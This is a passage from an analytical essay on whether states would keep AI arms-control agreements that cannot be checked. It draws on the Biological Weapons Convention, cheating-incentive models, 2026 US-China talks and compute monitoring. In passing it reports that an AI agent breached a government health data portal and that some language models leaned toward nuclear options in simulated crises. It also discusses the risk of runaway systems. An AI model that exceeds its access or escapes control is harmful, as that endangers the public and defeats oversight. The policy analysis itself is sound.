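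Critics answer that the Soviet leadership was expanding its weapons programme when it signed the convention. They consider the convention a bad example because it shows only that governments will sign a promise that nobody can check. Some add that the lack of inspections may have encouraged Soviet cheating by making it easier to believe the KGB's claim that the Americans were cheating too.

The campaigners accept the Soviet history and say it is why they also call for verification and enforcement, for example through an international agency that could inspect AI companies. This answers the charge that they are naive, but it makes the convention a weaker precedent for what they propose. The convention was easy to agree on partly because it required no inspections, and the later attempt to add them failed. It therefore shows that rivals can agree on a ban, but is no evidence that they will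 accept one with inspections.

Campaigners who want an AI treaty with inspections would do better to cite the START treaties or the Chemical Weapons Convention, since rival powers accepted inspections under each. But those agreements cover missiles, warheads and chemical stockpiles, which inspectors can count. Anyone who cites them as models has to show that AI has something comparable to count.

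The convention does support a more modest claim for red lines, because it helped hold governments to decisions they had already made for their own reasons. If the leading AI powers decided that some use of AI was worthless or too dangerous for themselves, a treaty could help that decision last, even without inspectors. It would do little to stop uses that one of them badly wanted.

### Doubts that limits can be negotiated

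James Lewis, a former American diplomat who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks calls for an international AI agreement are premature. Writing in August 2026, after researchers had used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria, he set three conditions for success. Governments must see the danger in the same way, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis, they must all agree that it needs to be dealt with, and few of them should take part, because each additional participant makes agreement harder. He found the first two conditions missing. China seemed to believe it could manage the risk without pausing development, and he suspected it might negotiate mainly to slow the Americans down.

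Lewis considers two possible agreements. In one, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia would promise not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons. He thinks they are too busy with other matters to make that promise. In the other, governments would ban AI systems above a set level of performance, much as the Missile Technology Control Regime restricts missile exports by range and payload. He argues that nobody yet understands AI well enough to choose a threshold that would last. He would rather adapt existing agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and he doubts that AI will ever need its own treaty.

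Lewis's argument about thresholds is the strongest part of his case. Governments can measure a missile's range, and a given range means the same thing ten years later, but a limit on AI performance could be out of date before they ratified it. They would also disagree about where to set the limit. Lewis recalls that in conventional arms talks, China used to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

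The biological convention fits his conditions less well. No crisis came before it, and the American government agreed to it because it was giving up little, not because it shared a fear with Moscow. It did meet his third condition, since American and Soviet negotiators worked out the text largely between themselves. His proposed promise on biological weapons would add almost nothing to the law. Article I covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already bans biological weapons designed with AI.

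His view that China would not talk is now partly out of date. Beijing had already confirmed in May that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026), and the talks began in September. But the two governments have not negotiated any limit on AI development, which is the kind of agreement he had in mind.

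### Confidence-building instead of arms control

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on defence, shares much of Lewis's pessimism about arms control. It argues that great powers have little interest in new arms treaties, that cheating on AI limits would be hard to detect, and that governments will not accept restrictions on a technology whose military value they cannot yet estimate. For now, it recommends voluntary confidence-building measures, which reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate without restricting what either may build.

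Their examples come from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misreading each other. In 1972 they signed an agreement to prevent incidents between their ships. In 1987 they added centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. The authors think AI could cause a similar crisis by accident. They write that a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran.

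The biological convention's annual declarations are also called confidence-building measures. The Soviet government filed one every year while it ran its weapons programme, which is a reason not to expect too much from such measures. War on the Rocks concedes that voluntary measures are easy to abandon, and that negotiating them can become an end in itself.

However, the hotline and the declarations serve different purposes. A government that wants to avoid an accidental war has a reason to use a hotline honestly, because a false message could cause that war, whereas one with a secret weapons programme has a strong reason to file a false declaration. AI measures are therefore likely to work best where both sides would lose from a misunderstanding. A channel for warning about a runaway AI system fits that description fairly well, but a yearly report on military AI projects would have the same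 weakness as the convention's declarations.

Accidents can give governments reasons both to disclose and to conceal. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union had good reasons to warn its neighbours, but its leaders thought they had better reasons to lie, because the truth would have exposed an illegal programme. A government might likewise hide an AI accident to avoid exposing a secret system.

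### What governments have agreed so far

Only two of the main recent understandings and declarations on AI mention outside checks, and neither is an agreement between rival governments.

| Agreement or declaration | Content | Form | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written summaries by both governments | None announced |
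| United States and China, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Separate statements, worded differently | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls | Signed but voluntary | Outside auditors, for the companies only |
| Call by 22 political leaders, September 2026 | Safety testing, shared reports of incidents, a possible UN body | Public declaration | Proposes a body able to verify compliance |
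| United States and China, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that involve AI | A spoken account by an American minister | None announced |

President Biden and Xi Jinping reached the 2024 understanding at their last meeting. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never made such a statement before. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both governments included the understanding in their written accounts, but that it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

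### The dialogue and the incident channel

In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for about eight hours of talks. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed the talks from the Chinese side. Officials from the two countries had already held formal AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the New York talks their first AI dialogue.

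Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington a few days later. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the president's preferred term for AI. China used looser language, saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control. Neither statement limited what either country may develop. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

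Little is public about how the channel would work. Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026) describes it as an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain what should happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

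Neither country could be sure the other was reporting everything, but some AI incidents may be easier to discover than a hidden laboratory. If an AI system built in one country breaks into computers in another, the victim may find the evidence on its own machines. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. An accident confined to the developer's own computers would leave no evidence abroad, so the other government would depend on the developer's country to report it.

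Bessent described larger plans in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That could make both countries' systems safer, and it would give their specialists some practice working together. But a government can share its testing methods without revealing which models it has tested or what it found.

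The White House had promised the next exchange by November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had chosen 27 November for the session, after the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and were preparing for it through their trade talks. Neither the session nor any results have been confirmed.

### Military decisions and the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

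Even Bessent's own words leave it unclear what was promised. In the interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A general who ordered an attack but let a swarm of drones choose its own targets would satisfy the second version and break the first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has defined a major action or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

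Parties to the biological convention have argued for fifty years about whether others are keeping their promises, but they have an agreed text to refer to. The two presidents' understanding has no such text, so a dispute would start with what they had promised. Outsiders would also find it very hard to tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. The understanding is closer to a shared opinion than to an arms agreement, but it may still be useful because both governments have their own reasons not to let software start a war.

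On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. The announcement was a change for Trump, who had opposed AI regulation, but so far it commits neither country to anything specific.

### Companies and other governments

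The White House accord is a domestic arrangement with no legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump and technology executives signed it on 29 September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Auditors might learn a good deal about a company's systems, but the accord, unlike Article IV of the biological convention, contains no promise to other countries.

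A larger group of countries has asked for real verification. Twenty-two political leaders, from twenty countries and the European Union, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" during the UN General Assembly in September. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) sets out their proposals. Companies would publish safety protocols and submit to compulsory testing and outside review, and governments would report serious incidents to one another. The United Nations would consider creating a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds.

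The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign. Neither did China, although its foreign ministry said on 28 September, according to Xinhua, that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

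Supporters of the biological inspection protocol faced a similar choice in 2001 and gave up after the United States rejected the protocol. The leaders who signed the AI declaration could set up a verification body among themselves, but its inspectors would have no right to enter the American and Chinese laboratories that build most frontier AI unless both countries joined.

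## Would states cheat on an AI agreement that cannot be checked?

Suppose the United States and China signed an agreement on advanced AI but admitted no inspectors. Each government would then have to decide for itself whether to keep its word, as the convention's parties have done since 1975. A simple formula sets out the incentive:

net gain from cheating = (1 − p)G − pL − D

Here p is the chance that other governments catch the cheater in time to respond, and G is the cheater's advantage if they don't. L is the penalty if they do, such as sanctions or the end of the agreement. D is the downside of the banned activity for the cheater whether or not anyone finds out, including the danger to its own people. A government that considers only these factors will cheat when the result is above zero.

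### The formula with invented numbers

The numbers in this table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The last column gives the chance of detection, (G − D) / (G + L), at which cheating is no longer worthwhile.

| Invented case | G | L | D | p | Net gain | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.1 | −2.2 | None |
| Frontier AI, cheater thinks the danger small | 50 | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 39 | 0.75 |
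| Frontier AI, cheater thinks the danger great | 50 | 10 | 45 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.08 |

In the biological case, the weapons' drawbacks outweigh their value, so a government would comply even if nobody could catch it cheating (with p at zero, the result is still −1). American officials held roughly this view in 1969. In his CEPA article, Lewis gives one reason for a high D: biological weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker.

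In the second case, the gain from cheating is so large that a one-in-ten chance of detection hardly matters. Other governments would have to catch three in four cheaters to remove the incentive to cheat. Harsher penalties are a poor substitute for better detection, because L would have to rise from 10 to 400 if the chance of detection stayed at one in ten.

The third case changes only D. If a government believes it would probably lose control of the system it was building, it sees cheating as harmful to itself, and the result falls to −1. The margin is narrow: if the chance of detection dropped from 10 to 5 per cent, cheating would be worthwhile again.

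Whether AI resembles the second case or the third depends on what leaders believe, and they can hold both beliefs at once. According to a Lawfare essay that argues against an AI race, those taking part think the winner will "rule the world". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, warns that people could lose control of AI and urges Washington and Beijing to gain time for safety work to catch up. For D to restrain both countries, both must take that danger seriously. If only one does, the other is still in the second row of the table.

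### Fear that the other side is cheating

The formula so far leaves out the rival's behaviour. Let q be the chance that the rival is secretly cheating, and V the harm a government would avoid by having cheated too. The net gain from cheating then rises by qV.

V was close to zero for the Americans in 1969 because they thought their own stockpile would not protect them against a Soviet one. A government that thought otherwise might reach a different result from the same starting point. If q is 0.5 and V is 6, which are again invented values, the result for the biological case rises from −2.2 to 0.8.

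Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that weak monitoring does less to deter cheating, makes it less likely that anyone will stop the cheats, and gives honest parties a reason to cheat first in case the others do. He assumes that the parties know the monitoring is weak, and that either each would gain by cheating whatever the other did, or each would comply if it trusted the other, but they don't trust each other.

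V could be very large for AI. The Lawfare essay warns that a country that comes second might be annihilated in a war against an opponent with unassailable AI-powered forces. In the table's third case, a V of 20 and a one-in-five chance that the rival is cheating would change the result from −1 to 3.

However, the belief that makes D large should also make V smaller. If nobody can control such a system, owning one is no defence against a rival's, and a government that suspects cheating has more reason to stop the rival than to copy it. This reasoning fails if the government thinks its rival might keep control of the system. It is also weaker if the rival seems bound to cause a disaster anyway, because the government's own restraint would then prevent very little.

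### The Soviet choice in the same terms

The Soviet decision looks less strange in these terms. The General Staff apparently valued surprise, so G was higher in Moscow than in Washington, and p was low because the country was closed. The penalty also turned out to be small, since years of Western protests brought no sanctions. Most of the danger fell on people like the residents of Sverdlovsk, who had no say in the decision.

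The role of fear of American cheating is less clear. The KGB's story that the American programme was continuing would have raised scientists' estimate of q, but the heads of Soviet intelligence probably did not believe it. Fear may therefore have helped to recruit and motivate people for a programme that the leadership wanted for other reasons.

The formula also treats a state as one person, but in the Soviet Union the programme's promoters stood to gain from it whether or not it helped the country, and would not have borne the diplomatic penalty themselves. AI laboratories and the ministries that fund them have a similar interest in telling leaders that the potential gain is large and the rival can't be trusted.

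### When monitoring reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, developed a fuller version of this model. In it, one state might arm and another watches. They call an agreement "closed" if the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites, and "open" if the other state helps, for instance by admitting inspectors. A closed agreement can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

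The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k and has a chance λ of producing the weapon within a given period. W is what the state can expect once it has the weapon, and P is what it gets if others catch and punish it. The left side is what the state stands to lose by cheating. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the watcher can use these savings to reward compliance. The state loses this reward if the effort succeeds, because it then reveals the weapon to use it in bargaining. It also loses the reward if the effort fails but the watcher detects it, which has a chance τ. The discount δ makes future payoffs count slightly less than present ones.

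The faster a rival can arm, and the more the new weapon would change the balance of power, the better a state's own intelligence has to be to detect cheating. It was good enough for the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and rivals could follow the work through newspapers and spies, so the great powers limited them for more than a decade without inspections. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but they succeeded in the early 1970s, when they could count each other's silos by satellite.

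Coe and Vaynman set aside the case of a state that would not arm even without an agreement, because no agreement is needed then. The United States was very nearly in that position on biological weapons after 1969. The Soviet Union was strongly tempted to arm, and Western intelligence about its program was poor, so on Coe and Vaynman's theory no agreement without inspections could have restrained it. It signed one anyway and broke it, which suggests that governments sometimes sign agreements that are worthless according to the theory.

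A state that cannot see enough on its own can ask for inspections, but inspectors may also learn things that would help in a war. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if some level of access is high enough to expose cheating and low enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. Britain refused inspection of its land and air forces between the world wars partly because inspectors would have seen how empty its military stores were. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes and also guarded his life. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and was trying to have him overthrown, so he had reason to fear inspections even after he had little left to hide.

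Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. A cheater would be no better off than in an open arms race, and both sides would save the cost of the race. This does not carry over easily to AI, because their model treats arming as waste, whereas companies train AI systems to sell them. They acknowledge that the model does not cover limits that sacrifice civilian activity. Their example is a hypothetical ban on all motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have been easy to check but would have badly damaged the civilian economy.

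Access to AI laboratories would create the same difficulty as access to Saddam's palaces. The buildings that train a company's next model may also do work for intelligence agencies. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that monitors who checked the size of a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. New technology does not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a tool that reveals more about compliance can also reveal more to spies. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying hands over less data, its rival grows more suspicious and demands more access, and the demand confirms the original fear.

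How much doubt is tolerable is also a political question. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, and that neither number came from a scientific measurement. Later that year both countries signed a treaty that did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

### Why some dual-use technologies are harder to limit

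In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this trade-off worst. They classified 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian versions, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors can then learn about much more than the banned item.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
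| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites: a "dead zone" |

Nuclear plants can serve civilian or military purposes, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments accept this because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of the armed forces. As space technology developed, it moved into the worst group, where inspections are necessary but reveal too much. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks failed, and American officials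 later concluded that only inspections could settle such doubts and that inspections would reveal too much.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement that Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone. They count it as support for their theory because its lack of verification made it a flawed institution. This reading makes their theory harder to refute, since both failed talks and a signed treaty would confirm it. Their claims about inspections are better supported, since the protocol's negotiators struggled with both of the problems they describe. The convention also shows that governments can still agree on a ban in the dead zone if enough of them think they are giving up little.

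Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to fail, because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. That seems right for a ban that depends on a system's purpose, but a limit on the size of training runs would not require anyone to judge purpose. Daley places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are big industrial installations but serve many users at once.

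### Biological weapons and frontier AI compared

The table compares the two fields on the points that determine the values in the formula.

| | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low in the view of most governments, high in the Soviet view | High and rising in the view of both leading powers |
| Economic value | None for the weapons, large for the biology behind them | Very large for the same systems a treaty would limit |
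| Speed to a decisive lead | No known programme has produced one | Unknown; some people expect a small lead to become permanent |
| Capable actors | Most industrial countries | A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China |
| Role of companies | Mostly bystanders that inspections would have burdened | The main developers |
| Visibility | Small sites that look like ordinary laboratories | Very large data centres, but invisible research and use |
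| Leaks | Defectors exposed programmes; skills were hard to pass on | Staff may talk, and a thief can copy a finished system |
| Taboo | Old and strong | None on development |

The difference in speed between biological weapons and AI may matter most. The Soviet Union cheated for about twenty years, but late detection was good enough because other countries had lost nothing they could not recover. In AI, Daley points out, rivals who discover a banned training run after the developer has finished and copied the model learn what happened but get no warning. He adds that a country that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to accept monitoring, while two countries that both expect to keep overtaking each other might welcome it.

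An agreement is easier to negotiate and monitor when there are few capable actors. *America First*, a commentary on whether the United States could slow down alone, claims that only one country can produce a frontier model and treats China as the only other with a serious AI industry. But cheating by any one party also matters more when there are fewer of them. The convention could survive a large violation by one of its founders, but a two-party agreement on AI could not.

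Because companies do most AI development, a government might break an AI agreement without knowing it. It would have to police its own firms before it could promise anything on their behalf. It would also hear objections from firms with a lot to lose, as the US government did from the drug industry over the inspection protocol. Unlike the drug companies, AI companies would be in the industry the treaty was written to control.

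Developing powerful AI carries no taboo, which affects both the penalties for cheating and the secrecy around it. No government admits to wanting biological weapons, but War on the Rocks quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan as calling for seizing the "commanding heights" of technology. A government caught training a banned model could present itself as a patriotic competitor, at home and perhaps abroad.

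### What outsiders can observe

The most visible part of AI is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres that need a lot of electricity and cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about 130 megawatts.

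Private researchers can already find many of these sites. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a map of large American data centres. According to TechSpot, the group estimates their computing capacity from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial pictures of cooling equipment. It found that Meta's Prometheus complex in New Albany, Ohio, draws roughly 691 megawatts. Governments with their own satellites and spies can presumably do better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists infrared images, which can show waste heat, and records from data centre equipment suppliers as sources of evidence.

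*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located only 15 per cent of the total. Its search covered only the largest sites, so a determined government could find more. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

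A government would have to work hard to hide a large cluster. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, but that the hands-on repairs a long training run needs would be extremely difficult there. Engineers could maintain an underground site much more easily and could disguise its construction as mining. Electricity use would not necessarily reveal the cluster, since some naval reactors could power such a cluster off the public grid.

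Cheating would become easier over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chips' computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, hardware equal to 100,000 H100s would need about 12 megawatts, close to the level at which satellites can no longer detect it reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous systems need less compute, governments will lose the ability to find hidden chips before they lose the ability to track new ones or monitor declared ones.

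### What they cannot observe

A satellite picture of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it, and how much they use". AI companies often rent their computing power, and some of the contracts are secret. A developer can also spread a training run over many smaller sites that do not stand out.

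Research on algorithms, which lets developers get more out of the same chips, is even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Barnett's estimate that researchers developed around half of the innovations in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test them. But a government could lawfully keep its large data centres, secretly improve its algorithms, and be ready to move quickly if the agreement collapsed.

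AI researchers are easier to identify than their experiments. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance the frontier of AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if many of them disappeared from public life. Watching for such disappearances will become less useful if AI systems take over the research, because a developer can copy these systems at will and they are far harder to detect than people.

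Outsiders also cannot tell who has stolen a finished model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone who copies the file of weights can run the model without training it. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers one report on American security. Another Lawfare article warns that spies can exploit weaknesses more easily where several companies share a data centre. By stealing a model, a state could defeat the purpose of an agreement while complying with every limit on training. But a cheater gains less from building a model that might be stolen, so poor security reduces G for everyone.

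### A halt to frontier training

States would be most tempted to break a promise to stop training more powerful systems, and outsiders would have serious difficulty detecting a violation. Data centres are visible, but if companies could still run existing models, a government could train a banned one inside a lawful facility, much as a legitimate laboratory once offered the best cover for a weapons programme. The building and its cooling towers would look the same from outside, and its electricity use would be much the same.

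A halt that also closed the largest data centres would be far easier to watch from space, but it would resemble the ban on motor vehicles that Coe and Vaynman describe. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres could make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of an air-traffic controller. That may be true, but only if the inspectors are in place.

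A halt that cannot be verified would probably fail unless both governments believed that continuing was close to suicidal. Even then it would be unstable, because safety research that reduced the danger would also make cheating more attractive. The governments would have to agree in advance on when a system would be safe enough to build, or one of them would decide for itself.

### A ban on a specified use

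For a ban on particular uses, the incentive to cheat depends almost entirely on the use. Letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons might save a few minutes in a crisis, but it risks an accidental war that would destroy the country that did it. War on the Rocks reports research in which some language models were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. A government that takes this seriously has a small G and a very large D, and will probably keep its promise even without verification.

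Nobody could check whether states were complying with such an agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that AI has nothing equivalent. An inspector who examined a command system one day could not rule out a software update the next.

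States would have more reason to cheat on limits to AI uses that win battles, such as choosing targets faster than an enemy can move them. A losing army would have a strong reason to remove the human from the decision, and the other side might never know. Vaynman and Volpe recommend that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology is in the dead zone, because others can observe the effects of an action. This approach would work better for a ban on using AI to attack hospitals' computers than for a rule about who approves a missile strike. They admit that it also means governments can respond only after the damage is done.

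### A development safety rule

Companies could still compete under a rule that required them to test new models for dangerous abilities and protect the models from theft. The gain from breaking the rule is the time and money saved. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that such rules are too small a burden to decide the race, and that it is uncertain whether they would help or hurt. Carnegie Endowment researchers report that China already requires companies to register and test models, and that this has not dramatically slowed innovation. A state that skipped the tests would also risk harm from its own faulty models. If G is 3, L is 2 and D is 4, which are again invented values, the result is −1 even with no chance of detection.

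Governments are more likely to neglect a safety rule than to break it deliberately. Many parties to the convention for decades ignored their duty to pass national laws, more from indifference than malice, and a foreign government would find it hard to tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Governments would have more reason to cheat if the rule became more burdensome. Holding back a model for two weeks of testing is a small burden, but holding it back until scientists understand how it works could amount to a halt, which governments would be more tempted to evade.

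### Incident notification

A government would cheat on a notification agreement by not reporting that it had lost control of an AI system. It would gain little from staying silent if the other side might mistake the runaway system for an attack, or would probably find out anyway. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggests that outsiders might detect such incidents from messages between AI agents, unusual energy or computing use, and financial anomalies, but says a serious effort would need intelligence agencies as well as public sources.

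The promise should therefore hold best for incidents that cross a border and least well for those that stay inside a secret project. Rivals can also use a channel like this to complain. President Obama used the line between Washington and Moscow in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks. Notification is easy to maintain, but it may stop during the kind of crisis it was created for. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness, according to the same article.

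### Could unchecked promises still hold?

People who think an agreement could hold without inspections can point out that governments would still have other sources of information. Newspapers and spies were enough to sustain the naval treaties for years, and a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is at least as hard to hide as a battleship. A government considering a secret programme would have to consider thousands of suppliers, engineers and researchers who might talk. It could not be sure of its chance of being caught, and might overestimate it.

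A legal ban would also make frontier research harder to carry out. Scher guesses that if countries made it a crime, the effort devoted to it worldwide would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because investors would leave and most scientists would not want to risk prison. He calls the figure speculative, but a secret programme would certainly find it harder to raise money and recruit. It would also be slower than an open race, which would reduce its lead and give others more time to notice it.

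The compliant side would keep its chips, its data centres and most of its experts, so it could resume training if it caught the other side cheating. An AI agreement would therefore be more like stopping work on new weapons than handing in existing ones, provided that the cheater's lead was small enough to close.

The opposing argument is that such promises would disarm only honest countries, because some countries are easier to watch than others. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union. American companies answer to courts, shareholders and reporters, and their employees talk. In another invented example, rivals would catch an American violation eight times in ten and a Chinese one once in ten. With the values for frontier AI in the second row of the first table, cheating would be worth −3 to the United States and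 39 to China, so the same agreement would restrain only the United States.

American secrecy can also be very effective, so the gap may be smaller than this. The Chinese government could reasonably reply that the United States has more chips to hide, more capable spies, and laboratories that already work for its armed forces. The problem for the agreement is that each side can plausibly claim that the other is cheating undetected, and neither can disprove the claim.

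The argument that an honest country could resume training also depends on how much a lead matters. The country could catch up if a six-month lead is worth little, but if such a lead is decisive, as some of the people urging a race believe, it would discover the violation too late. The convention's history offers little reassurance, because no biological programme ever gave its owner a decisive lead.

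The optimists have the better argument about the three narrower obligations, at least where breaking the promise would bring little advantage, but the pessimists have the better argument about a halt. Governments' belief in the danger was supposed to make compliance possible, but relying on it strengthens the pessimists' case. If that belief were the only thing holding governments back, the government least worried about losing control of AI would be the most likely to cheat, and it would end up with the most powerful systems.

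## What could stand in for inspections in an AI agreement

Two governments that refuse routine inspections could still agree on other ways of learning about violations. These would probably not raise the chance of detection enough to sustain a halt to frontier training, but a lower chance can sustain a promise that requires them to give up less. The fullest draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task). The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies partly on inspectors, but many of its other tools could work without them.

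### Declarations that somebody has to read

A yearly declaration on AI could list a country's large data centres, the models its companies had trained and the safety tests they had run. Scher and colleagues also want advance notice. Under their draft, a government would report any training run above 10²² operations (single calculations by the chips) before it began, including the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Advance notice is more useful than a report on the previous year, because other governments can compare it with what happens next. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China makes companies register their models, so the Chinese government should already have some of this information.

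Analysts could check a country's declaration without visiting its sites. AI Frontiers suggests requiring the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales records, which analysts could compare with the computing power each country declares. UN inspectors caught Iraq in essentially this way, by comparing its imports with their declared use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds financial audits and simple plausibility checks. Analysts would question, for instance, an AI company's claim that it had used a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations.

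A cheating government would give a banned run an innocent label, split it into pieces too small to report, or use chips missing from the sales records. The reporting threshold would also become laxer over time if it stayed the same. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a run just under the threshold three years after signing would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at signing. After five years, the usual gap between the biological convention's review conferences, the factor would be 243. The analysts therefore need authority to propose new thresholds. Few governments seem to study the returns filed under the biological convention, which suggests that the analysts also need a written mandate from the start.

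### Incident reports with a threshold

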